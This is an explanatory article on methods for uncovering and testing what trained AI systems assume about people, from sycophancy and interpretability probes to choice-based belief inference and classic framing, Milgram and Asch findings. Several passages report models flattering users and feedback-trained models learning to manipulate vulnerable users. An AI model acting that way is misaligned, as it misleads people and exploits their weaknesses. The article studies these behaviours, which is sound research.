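# Finding and checking what trained AI systems assume about how people behave

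## What it means for a trained system to assume something about people

A trained AI system that deals with people, such as a chatbot, a tutoring program or a robot in a shared workspace, acts on expectations about how people will respond to it. Its developers seldom write these expectations down. The expectations form during training, in a network of numbers that nobody can simply read, and some of them are wrong. Researchers in machine learning and psychology have developed several ways to find them and compare them with what people do.

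Personal advice is a simple example. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people ask strangers whether something they did was wrong. One poster had left bags of trash on a tree branch after finding no bins in a park. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares two answers to this post. A human reader told the poster off, saying that the lack of bins is deliberate and that visitors should take their trash with them. GPT-4o, a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next), replied that the poster had done nothing wrong, praised the intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

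The comforting reply makes sense if the person asking wants reassurance more than a verdict and would take criticism badly. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) found that models often assume users want validation. But the reply doesn't state that assumption, and the model may instead have lax standards about litter, in which case its mistake is about parks rather than the user. Reading the reply isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

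### Policy, implicit theory and assumed response

A policy is the trained mapping from situations to actions. For a language model, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next output. For a game-playing agent, the situation is the state of the board or screen and the action is the next move. A policy usually involves chance, so the same situation can lead to different actions.

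The implicit theory of human behavior in a policy is the set of expectations about people's responses that its outputs depend on, whether or not it ever states them. Its smallest unit is the assumed response, the probability that the policy in effect assigns to one human reaction:

P(response | situation, action)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given", so the expression is the probability of a particular reaction, given the situation and the system's action. In the park case, the situation is the post, the possible actions include comfort and criticism, and one possible reaction is a click on the thumbs-up button. Suppose a policy trained to collect these clicks behaves as if comfort earned one with probability 0.9 and criticism with probability 0.4. It will then choose comfort. If real users would click the button after honest criticism with probability 0.85, choosing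 comfort gains almost no extra clicks and deprives the user of an honest answer.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) treats the assistant as a policy and the user as the "transition function" of its environment, the rule that determines what comes next from the conversation so far and the assistant's latest reply. In these terms, an assumed response is the policy's working estimate of that rule.

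We say "in effect" because the number 0.4 need not exist anywhere in the network. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that an agent can respond perfectly to a partner without holding any explicit model of that partner. Simple rules can also look like an understanding of other minds. In a classic psychological test, a character called Sally puts a marble in a basket, someone moves it while she is away, and the subject has to say where she will look. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that a subject can answer correctly by applying the rule "people look for things where they last saw them", without considering Sally's beliefs. For similar reasons, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues use "assumptions" as shorthand, without claiming that models have beliefs.

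Saying that a trained system "assumes" something about people is shorthand, but it can be tested. If a policy's outputs depend on an expectation about people, they should change when there are signs that a different sort of person is present. They should also change if the policy is trained with people who react differently. If neither makes a difference, there is little reason to say that the policy assumes anything about people.

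### Susceptibility, prediction and conduct

Studies of what models assume about people often conflate three quantities. Susceptibility is how far the model's own answers shift under framing (the same facts in different words), authority or pressure. Prediction is what the model forecasts when asked how people will react. Conduct is how the model treats people when success at its own task depends on their reaction. Only prediction and conduct bear on the model's implicit theory of human behavior, because susceptibility describes how the model itself responds.

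A model's own response to authority, its forecast of how people will respond, and the way it tries to persuade them can be inconsistent with one another. Suppose a health office wants more people to book flu vaccinations and is considering a letter with an immunology professor's endorsement. A researcher first gives the model a false medical claim with the professor's name attached, and the model rejects it as firmly as it did without the name. When asked how people would react to the endorsement, the model forecasts a large rise in bookings. But when told to write whichever letter will bring in the most bookings, it leaves the professor out and fills the page with statistics, as if the endorsement would not help. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would reach a different conclusion about "the model's view of authority" depending on which test it was.

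Psychologists can usually assume that a person who predicts what someone will do will also act on that prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't take this for granted in language models. Theory of mind is the general term for attributing beliefs, aims and feelings to others and reasoning from them. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. For example, a model playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock can correctly predict the next rock and still spread its own moves evenly over the three options. They measure this failure as regret, which is the reward the best possible response would have earned minus the reward the model earned. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the same split the "knowing-doing gap".

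*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) distinguishes recognizing what someone believes from using that belief to predict their behavior. A model might correctly identify that a shopper does not know the milk in a sealed carton is sour, yet predict that she will put it back on the shelf.

Role-play blurs the boundary between prediction and susceptibility. The question "Would you rather have $5 for certain or an even chance of $10?" tests a model's own leanings if the model answers for itself, but the answer is a forecast about people if the instructions tell the model to answer as a typical participant would. Published summaries do not always make clear which of the two a study measured.

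Conduct is the hardest of the three to interpret. Moore and colleagues observe that someone can persuade by working out what a particular listener knows and values, or by using arguments and rhetoric that work on nearly everyone. The two can look alike to an observer, so a system's success at persuasion is weak evidence that it has modeled the individual listener. That success may still rest on an expectation about people in general.

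### Where the assumptions come from

A language model first learns about people from text they have written. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) suggest that because editors remove mistakes and fallacies from books and articles, training on them may make people seem more rational to a model than they are. Much of this text also records people talking to each other, and people may want different things from a friend than from a machine.

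Next, developers have people rate a model's answers, then train the model toward the answers those people prefer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) gives this as a reason to expect sycophancy, which means agreeing with or validating users more than the facts or the users' interests warrant.

Some systems also learn from reward that comes directly from their users, such as thumbs-up clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that such training favors any behavior that influences the source of the reward, including exploiting a user's weaknesses.

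Training partners are the remaining source of assumptions, both in language models and in other systems. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that an agent that practices a cooperative game with copies of itself learns to expect partners who play as it does. Chatbots can learn similar expectations from simulated users. According to Suh and colleagues, simulated users tend to be predictable and overly cooperative, while real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

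### Tools for finding and checking assumptions

*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of model of human decisions. A forward model predicts what people will do from their beliefs and aims. An inverse model infers their beliefs and aims from what they did. Forward models commonly start from the assumption that people are rational. In its simplest form, this means that people choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each payoff times its probability. An even chance of $10 or nothing has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as a certain $5, so this model predicts that people will be indifferent between the two. A forward model that includes a dislike of risk predicts that they will choose the certain $5.

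An inverse model usually applies Bayes' rule to a forward model. The probability of an aim given an action is proportional to the probability of the action given the aim, multiplied by how common the aim is overall. Suppose half of all users want comfort and half want a verdict, and that 60% of the comfort-seekers but only 30% of the verdict-seekers would phrase their question as "did I mess up?" The probability that a user who asks this wants comfort is then two thirds. Errors in the forward model carry over to the inverse model. If the true figure for verdict-seekers is also 60%, the phrase doesn't help distinguish the two groups, and the probability is only one half.

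Other tools look inside the network. As a language model processes text, each of its successive layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe is a simple predictor that takes this list (call it h), multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant:

score = v · h + b

Researchers choose the weights v and the constant b so that the score matches some known property of the examples, such as whether the user is a child. For example, with two activations h = (2, 1), weights v = (0.3, −0.1) and b = 0.1, the score is 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6. Real models have far more activations. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used 5,120 per layer in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* to look for a chatbot's "user model", its internal representation of the current user's age, gender, education and social standing.

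A successful probe shows only that a feature can be decoded from a model's activations, not that the model uses it to produce its output. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) insist on separating these two claims in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Probes can also detect the wrong feature. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of probes for truth that may have picked up other features that correlated with truth in their training data.

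Steering tests whether the model uses a direction. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv, and checks whether the output changes. In the toy case, α = 2 turns (2, 1) into (2.6, 0.8) and raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8. If v stands for "wants emotional support" and the replies grow more soothing as α rises, the model probably uses something along that direction. Exactly what it uses can remain unclear, because the direction may represent a feature of language that only correlates with the assumption, as Cheng, Sieh and colleagues acknowledge of their own method.

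A counterfactual test changes the input rather than the network, and compares the outputs for two inputs that differ in only one feature. For the trash in the tree, one could submit the post once as written and once as a report of what a neighbor did. If the model has lax standards about litter, both verdicts should be mild. A harsher verdict on the neighbor suggests that the model was lenient because the user was at fault. Changing only one feature is difficult, because a post about a neighbor may also read as a complaint, and the model may tend to agree with complaints too.

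Checking an assumption, once it has been found, requires knowing how people actually respond, and the best evidence comes from randomized experiments. These experiments estimate the treatment effect, which is the average change in people's responses that an intervention causes. The same person can't both receive and not receive the professor's letter, so the effect on one person can't be observed. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the difference between their responses estimates the average effect. If 34% of those who got the endorsed letter book an appointment and 30% of those who got the plain one do, the estimated effect is 4 percentage points. In the notation above, a treatment effect compares the responses to two actions in the same situation, which is the comparison needed for a policy to choose between them.

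Experiments use different scales, so researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average. A shift from 50 to 54 on an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 20 is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, this effect moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

Correlation, a number between −1 and 1, measures how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together, but not whether they are similar in size. Suppose three interventions have true effects of 1, 2 and 3 points and a model forecasts 10, 20 and 30. The correlation is 1, yet the forecasts are off by 18 points on average. Predicting no effect for all three would have been off by an average of 2 points.

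### Why errors matter

How much harm a wrong assumption does depends on whether the system is competing with people or helping them. Carroll and colleagues show this with two small games. In the competitive game, the AI plans for the strongest human reply and expects a payoff of 3. The human blunders, and the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, the AI expects a shared payoff of 8 because it assumes its human partner will make the best move. The human makes a different move, and both get 1, the worst possible result. The AI overestimates the human in both games, but this does harm only in the cooperative one, and most uses of AI systems are closer to that game.

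A system's assumptions about people affect the everyday advice it gives. An assistant that assumes people weigh probabilities correctly may give a patient a table of risks without explaining it. One that assumes people can't handle criticism will flatter them, so a user who describes leaving trash on a tree in a park comes away believing that this was acceptable.

These assumptions also matter in simulation, because researchers increasingly use language models as stand-ins for the public to test a message or policy before real people see it. If the simulated public is too reasonable or too easily swayed, planners will misjudge the real public in the same way. They may not notice the error, because simulated people who behave as the planners expect will seem realistic.

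Unlike these cases, manipulation can rest on a correct assumption. A system might correctly assume that a particular lonely user will reward it for encouraging a bad habit. Checking that assumption against human data would not flag the manipulation. Williams and colleagues therefore compare what a trained model says to users who are open to such influence with what it says to everyone else.

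## What choices alone can reveal about a system's assumptions

A system's choices are the easiest evidence for an outsider to collect, because anyone who can run the system can record what it does, even if its developer keeps the network private. A revealed belief is an assumption inferred from these choices rather than from the system's answers to questions. Economists have tried for decades to infer people's beliefs from their choices. The main obstacle is that a choice depends on both what the chooser expects and what the chooser values, and it seldom shows how much each contributed.

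### How choices mix beliefs with rewards

The simplest model of a policy assumes that it chooses the action with the highest expected reward, given its assumed responses:

expected reward of an action = Σ P(response | situation, action) × reward(response) − cost(action)

The symbol Σ means adding up the products for all possible responses. Suppose a health assistant can send a patient either a plain message about a vaccination or one that cites an expert. It gains V if the patient complies by booking an appointment, and nothing otherwise. Citing the expert costs c, perhaps because training penalized long messages. If the policy in effect expects a booking with probability p_plain after the plain message and p_expert after the other one, the expected rewards are V × p_plain and V × p_expert − c. The policy therefore cites the expert only if

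V × (p_expert − p_plain) > c

A researcher can raise c step by step and note where the policy stops citing the expert. Suppose policy A has V = 10 and expects the expert to raise the chance of a booking from 0.40 to 0.65, a gap of 0.25. Policy B has V = 5 and expects a rise from 0.30 to 0.80, a gap of 0.5. V times the gap is 2.5 for both policies, so both switch at c = 2.5 and make the same choice at every other value of c. If V is positive, the researcher can conclude that it is at least 2.5, because the gap can't exceed 1. But the switching point doesn't show whether the policy expects the expert to have a large effect or places a high value on bookings. It also doesn't show whether the policy expects the expert to raise or lower the chance of a booking. A policy with V = −10, which tries to prevent bookings and expects the expert to lower the chance of one by 0.25, would make the same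 choices.

Real policies also choose with some randomness. A common way to model this is

log-odds of citing the expert = α × (V × (p_expert − p_plain) − c)

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of citing the expert divided by the probability of not citing one. The number α measures how sharply choices follow expected reward: at α = 0 the policy chooses at random, and as α grows it almost always takes the better option. Observing choices at several costs reveals α and the product of V and the gap, but still doesn't separate the two factors. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated decision-makers of this general kind, with known settings, and then tried to recover the settings from their choices. The estimates of α were good, and the 90% intervals contained the true value in 45 of 50 runs. The estimates of beliefs and values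 stayed wide, because a change in one could make up for a change in the other.

This ambiguity matters when conditions change. Suppose a clinic adds a bonus worth 5 for each booking. Citing the expert is now worth 15 × 0.25 = 3.75 to policy A and 10 × 0.5 = 5 to policy B. If citing the expert costs 4, A sends the plain message and B cites the expert. A researcher who had mistaken one policy for the other would predict the wrong message.

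*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods that infer rewards from behavior. An observer can always assign a policy a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability with which it takes each action. This reward fits the observed behavior perfectly, yet predictions based on it can fail in a new environment. Economists often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, so that they can solve for the rewards. This approach can't reveal a system's mistaken assumptions about people, because it presupposes that the system's beliefs are correct.

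Observing the policy in more than one environment can help. In the example, the bonus moves A's switch point by 1.25 and B's by 2.5, and dividing each shift by 5 gives that policy's gap. But this works only if the policy values the bonus at exactly 5, which the researcher must assume.

A related problem arises if a policy values the same outcome differently for different people. Suppose an assistant softens its criticism for everyone. It may assume that 40% of users are fragile and give each one's distress a weight of 5, or assume that 20% are fragile and give each one's distress a weight of 10. Both average 2 per user, so the softening alone doesn't reveal which assumption the assistant makes. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) shows that ordinary choices can't identify beliefs when values vary with the state of the world in this way.

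### Comparing a person with a known probability

A different kind of choice can separate the belief from the reward. Give the assistant a device that books the appointment with a known probability q, at the same cost c as citing the expert. The expected reward of the device is V × q − c, and that of the expert message is V × p_expert − c. The cost cancels, and so does V as long as it is positive, so the policy is indifferent exactly when

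q = p_expert

The researcher raises q until the policy switches to the device. Policy A switches at 0.65 and policy B at 0.80, although they were indistinguishable in the earlier test. A second comparison, between the plain message and a free device, gives 0.40 for A and 0.30 for B. Dividing the old switch point of 2.5 by the difference between each policy's two probabilities gives V, which is 2.5 / 0.25 = 10 for A and 2.5 / 0.5 = 5 for B.

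Experimenters have long used this method on people. *Explaining the BDM* presents it as a list of 100 questions, each offering a choice between $20 if some event occurs and a stated chance of the same $20. The chance rises from 1% to 100% down the list, and the chance at which someone switches to it is their probability for the event. For a language model, a researcher could describe the device in the prompt, for instance as an automatic booking system with a known success rate. For an agent trained in a simulator, the device could be an extra action. In either case, the method works only if the policy treats the stated q as the real one. An agent that has never encountered such a device may respond to its novelty.

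The method also requires that the policy's reward depend on the outcome and not on the means. Suppose the policy gets an additional reward k just for persuading the patient itself. The switch point then becomes

q = p_expert + k/V

With k = 1, policy A switches at 0.75 instead of 0.65, and policy B switches at 1 instead of 0.80, so policy B appears to assume that the expert message is certain to work. A dislike of appeals to authority would make k negative and lower the estimates.

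People care about how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020) studied people who could win money either by placing in the top half on a task or through a random draw. Many people like to bet on themselves, so someone who sees a 60% chance of success may still prefer that bet to a draw with a 70% chance. Using the known-probability method, the researchers found that participants reported beliefs about themselves 18% higher than their true ones. When both options were bets on participants' own performance, in two different tasks, the average reported chance of placing in the top half was 54%, close to the 50% that a group without overconfidence would report. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) found that people generally demanded better odds when another person, rather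 than a chance device, decided the same payoffs.

A trained assistant could also have such preferences. If its training discouraged acting without a user's consent, it may avoid a device that books appointments automatically, even when q is high. Following the remedy that Benoît and colleagues used, an experimenter could make the device resemble the real option as closely as possible, for example by having it deliver a message that a known share of patients act on.

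The other requirement is consistency. When choices are noisy, the log-odds of choosing the expert over the device are αV × (p_expert − q). If αV = 10 and q is 0.05 below p_expert, the policy chooses the expert only about 62% of the time, and it takes more than 100 repeated choices to distinguish this reliably from a coin toss. Researchers can at least ask a language model the same question many times in fresh conversations, which they can't do with a person. Even with known probabilities, though, the estimates can be imprecise. Helzner added choices among lotteries with stated probabilities to the simulations. In theory these choices identify the decision-maker's values, but they narrowed the estimates of those values by less than 1% compared with the same number of ordinary choices. Unlike the device, those lotteries did not target a particular switch point.

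Averaging over many trials removes noise but not a systematic effect of wording. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, presented decisions with identical payoffs in three ways: as a probability threshold, as penalties for two kinds of error, and as a bet. Weaker models acted at different thresholds depending on the presentation, and often took the bet only at a higher probability. Their switch points therefore partly reflect the wording of the question. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

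### Splitting behavior into aims and errors

The known-probability comparison works because the researcher makes assumptions about the policy in advance. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how little an observer can conclude without such assumptions. The paper is about an AI that watches a person and tries to infer what the person wants, but its argument applies equally to a person watching an AI. The paper divides behavior into a reward function, which represents the agent's aims, and a planner, which turns those aims into actions. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases, which for an assistant would include its false assumptions about people.

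Their observer already knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so more data can't help. Even then, every reward function is compatible with the behavior, because there is always some planner that turns that reward into those actions. Consider an assistant that comforts everyone who asks whether they did something wrong. We might explain this by saying that it seeks approval and wrongly expects people to take criticism badly. But these explanations fit equally well:

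- The assistant has no aims, and its planner produces comfort whatever the reward.
- It gets a reward for doing exactly what it does, and it pursues that reward perfectly.
- It gets a penalty for comforting people, and its planner always picks the worst action.

None of these explanations involves any assumption about how people respond.

Choosing the simplest explanation won't settle whether the assistant is trying to help people and succeeding, or trying to harm them and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. With a little more code, a program that produces a full explanation can also produce the behavior, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behavior itself. The three odd explanations add almost nothing to that description. A sensible explanation probably adds more, because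 it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. Each sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, with the opposite aims and a planner that works against those aims.

The proof that any reward fits any behavior is correct but trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. Their claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture, which they support by observing that people disagree about what counts as irrational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgments. They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior.

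The requirement that reward depend only on outcomes is an assumption of this kind. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, need a similar one to test whether a model's stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind its decisions. They require that the value of an action depend only on the action and the true state of the world, though they don't assume what those values are. If the value could also depend on how the case is worded, every decision could be explained without any beliefs, by a reward for doing whatever the model does.

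### When a policy must contain a model of its environment

The problem is easier if the researcher knows the policy's goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that take a goal as an input, much as an assistant takes an instruction. They infer a model of the environment from the policy and the goal, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the policy and a model of the environment. Their world model consists of estimates of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. If the next state is a person's reaction, the assumed response is an estimate of P.

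They prove that an agent must have learned such a model if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals. A goal can consist of several steps in order, and the number of steps is its depth, n. For goals up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate. The environment must have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the probabilities of moving between them must not change over time. Every state must also be reachable from every other.

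To extract the model, the researcher gives the agent a series of either-or goals. In the health example, the agent would send the expert message n times and could succeed either by getting at most r bookings or by getting more than r. Its actions show which option it is pursuing. When r is 0, getting more than r is usually easier. When r equals n, getting at most r is certain. As r increases, an ideal agent switches from pursuing more than r to pursuing at most r at about the median number of bookings, which is roughly P × (n + 1). If it switches at r = 30 out of 100 attempts, P is about 0.3. As with the device, both options earn the same prize, so its size doesn't matter.

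An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which limits the accuracy of the estimate P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. For a much less reliable agent, with δ = 0.5, the error at depth 101 is still at most about 0.09. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

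A second theorem shows that the result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even a perfect agent of this kind needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. An assistant that has learned only to pick the best next reply may therefore rank replies without estimating how likely each one is to work.

### Why neither result settles the case of people

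An assistant that deals with people is unlikely to meet the conditions that Richens and colleagues assume. It can't see a user's mood or beliefs. Repeated attempts are also not equivalent, because people change over time and a patient can't unread a message. The guarantee is also weak for rare reactions. If one user in 100 reacts badly to a message, the error bound at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, larger than the probability itself, so the agent could be treating this reaction as impossible.

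A more basic difficulty is that the theorem recovers the true probabilities. If the agent is competent, as the theorem assumes, its model must be close to the truth, which leaves little room for the mistaken assumptions that a researcher wants to find. Richens and colleagues offer a variant in which the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, errors included. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it consistently, and both are in question for a chatbot.

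Armstrong and Mindermann's result has the opposite limitation, because it allows for any aims and any degree of irrationality and assumes the observer sees only behavior. Researchers who study an AI system may know what reward it received in training, and may be able to examine its network or retrain it with people who respond differently. This evidence is imperfect, since a policy may not pursue the reward used in training, but it makes some explanations much more plausible than others. An imperfect policy that deals with people falls between the two results, and neither measures how accurately anyone can recover its mistakes.

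### Is the theory inside the system?

Researchers and philosophers also disagree about what it means for a system to have a theory of people. On one view, the theory is a useful summary of behavior. Smolin and Wilder cite a definition by the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. The best argument for this view is that we already attribute beliefs to one another without inspecting anyone's brain, because doing so lets us predict what people will do.

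Smolin and Wilder provide evidence that this works for language models. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 answers, including probability estimates and decisions. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

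On the opposing view, a system has a theory of people only if something inside it represents how they respond and affects what it does. The best argument for this view is that finding beliefs that fit a system's choices proves too little. Richens and colleagues point out that a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage can be used to assign beliefs and values even to a policy that acts at random. Yamin and colleagues similarly caution that a model that passes their tests is only indistinguishable, on the cases tested, from some rational agent with the stated belief.

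The theorem of Richens and colleagues shows that a capable policy must contain the information in a world model. This doesn't favor representation, because the theorem applies to any design, including a vast table that lists an action for every goal and history. They also note that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behavior could arise without explicit representation, because an agent can keep consulting the world itself.

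The two views make different predictions about new situations. Suppose the health assistant starts serving a region where patients distrust experts, and its instructions mention this. If the assistant relies on an internal estimate of how much experts persuade people, it should stop citing experts, forecast fewer bookings from messages that cite them, and switch to the booking device at a lower q. These changes should occur together, and changing the estimate directly inside the network should have the same effects. If "it expects experts to persuade people" only summarizes its past behavior, there is no particular reason to expect the changes together. The assistant might forecast fewer bookings but keep citing experts. A supporter of the summary view would then revise the summary, so each new situation requires a new test.

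The most capable models that Smolin and Wilder tested carried their beliefs over to new situations. The researchers' statistical model still predicted these models' decisions accurately for whole subject areas and ways of presenting a decision that had been left out when fitting it. This would be expected if the models relied on a shared internal estimate, although Smolin and Wilder leave open whether one exists. Part of the belief may also form during the conversation. When two models reasoned about a case several times before giving a probability, about half of the variation in their answers depended on which line of reasoning the model had written. All of these tests involved single decisions about a fact that was already settled, such as whether a player was the werewolf. They did not test whether an assistant can anticipate reactions that its own words help to cause, as it must when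 trying to persuade someone.

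## How people respond to framing, authority and group pressure

Researchers can check a system's assumptions about framing, authority and group pressure against decades of psychology experiments. Textbooks often give a single figure for each effect. Some of these figures have held up in later experiments, but others were far too high or apply to only one version of a study. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a model is right about people just by comparing its answer with a textbook figure.

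### Framing

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave short questionnaires to students in classrooms at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. One problem asked them to imagine that a disease would kill 600 people unless the government acted. A group of 152 students chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and one with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students read about the same two programs described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second, there was a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of these students chose the certain option.

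The most informative replication, the "Many Labs" project (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*), ran the disease problem with 6,271 people in 36 samples from several countries. The effect was 0.60 standard deviations, with a 99% interval from 0.53 to 0.67, compared with 1.13 in the original study. If the two programs are about equally popular overall, 0.60 corresponds to a difference of about 29 percentage points. The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples and did not differ reliably between the United States and other countries or between laboratory and online samples. The direction described in textbooks is therefore right, but a model that forecast a 50-point difference would be too high by about 20 points.

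The psychologist David Mandel suggested that the framing effect comes from loose wording, because "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be. Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, tested more precise wording and still found the effect. But even the precise version is a single scenario about one disease. In *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, a commentary on Many Labs, Monin and Oppenheimer recommend using several versions of each scenario, which gives more realistic estimates of an effect's size.

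The disease problem is also hypothetical, so participants had nothing at stake. Tversky and Kahneman did test real payoffs with a different problem, which asked people to make two choices about money side by side. In the hypothetical version, 73% picked a pair of options that together gave a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Another pair gave the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is better whether they win or lose. A similar pattern appeared when a different group played for real money. Changing the presentation had a much larger effect. When the researchers added up the options and showed people the two combined gambles, all 86 participants chose the better one.

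### Authority

Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on authority at Yale University in the early 1960s. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), he recruited 40 men for what they thought was research on memory. An experimenter told each man to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, increasing the voltage each time, from 15 to 450 volts in 30 steps. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue. Twenty-six of the 40 men (65%) continued to 450 volts. Fourteen Yale psychology students who read a description of the study had predicted, on average, that about 1% would.

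Textbooks usually give the 65% figure, but Milgram ran many variations, which he collected in *Obedience to Authority* (1974):

| Version of the experiment | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, pounds on the wall | 65% |
| Run-down office building with no visible link to Yale | 48% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Participant has to hold the learner's hand on a metal plate | 30% |
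| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 21% |
| An apparently ordinary person gives the orders | 20% |
| Two fellow "teachers" refuse to go on | 10% |

Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled 21 of Milgram's conditions in *Meta-Milgram* and found that 44% of participants continued to the maximum shock. This average depends on which variations Milgram chose to run. A model that assumes "about two thirds of people obey authority" has learned the result of just one version of the experiment.

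Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment in *Replicating Milgram* (2009). To protect participants, he screened out people the study might distress and stopped everyone after 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to be let out. In Milgram's studies, 79% of those who continued past this point went on to the maximum of 450 volts. In Burger's study, 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in the matching version of Milgram's. With 40 people in each group, chance could easily produce that difference. The result suggests that people had not become much less obedient since the 1960s, but it doesn't show how many would have reached 450 volts.

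Researchers still disagree about why Milgram's participants continued. Milgram thought they stopped feeling responsible and saw themselves as instruments of the experimenter. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that participants identified with the scientific project and believed it was worth the discomfort. The experimenter had four scripted prompts, and the last, "You have no other choice, you must go on", was the most clearly an order. *In Their Own Words* (Burger, Girgis and Manning, 2011) reports that nobody in Burger's sessions continued after hearing this prompt, which is some evidence for Haslam and Reicher's view. But these participants had already resisted three earlier prompts, so they were probably the most reluctant to begin with.

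A third explanation is that many participants saw through the deception. Perry and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, studied the questionnaires that participants filled in afterwards and found that those who believed the learner was in pain were more likely to have refused. The 65% may therefore include people who thought they were hurting nobody. But participants who had gone to 450 volts also had a good reason to say they had doubted the shocks were real. These explanations lead to different predictions in new settings. For example, an AI assistant should get more compliance by being blunt if people obey orders as such, but by explaining the purpose of a request if they follow authorities whose aims they share.

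Two hospital studies show that obedience depends on what people know and whether they can ask others. Hofling and colleagues (1966) had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 nurses and tell them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one started to do so before a researcher stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, 31 said they would refuse. In Rank and Jacobson's (1977) study, nurses knew the drug well and could consult colleagues, and only 2 of 18 prepared to give the overdose.

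Most appeals to authority in a chatbot's replies are milder, such as attaching a respected name to a statement. Many Labs tested this by having participants rate their agreement with a quotation attributed to either George Washington or Osama bin Laden. Agreement was 0.32 standard deviations higher with Washington's name. The difference was larger in American samples, presumably because Washington's name carries more weight there.

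### Group pressure

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a participant had to say which of three lines was as long as a reference line. Before answering, he heard several other people, all working with Asch, give the same wrong answer. The 123 participants gave wrong answers in 36.8% of these trials. This figure is a share of answers, though textbooks sometimes report it as "a third of people conform". About a quarter of the participants never went along with the group.

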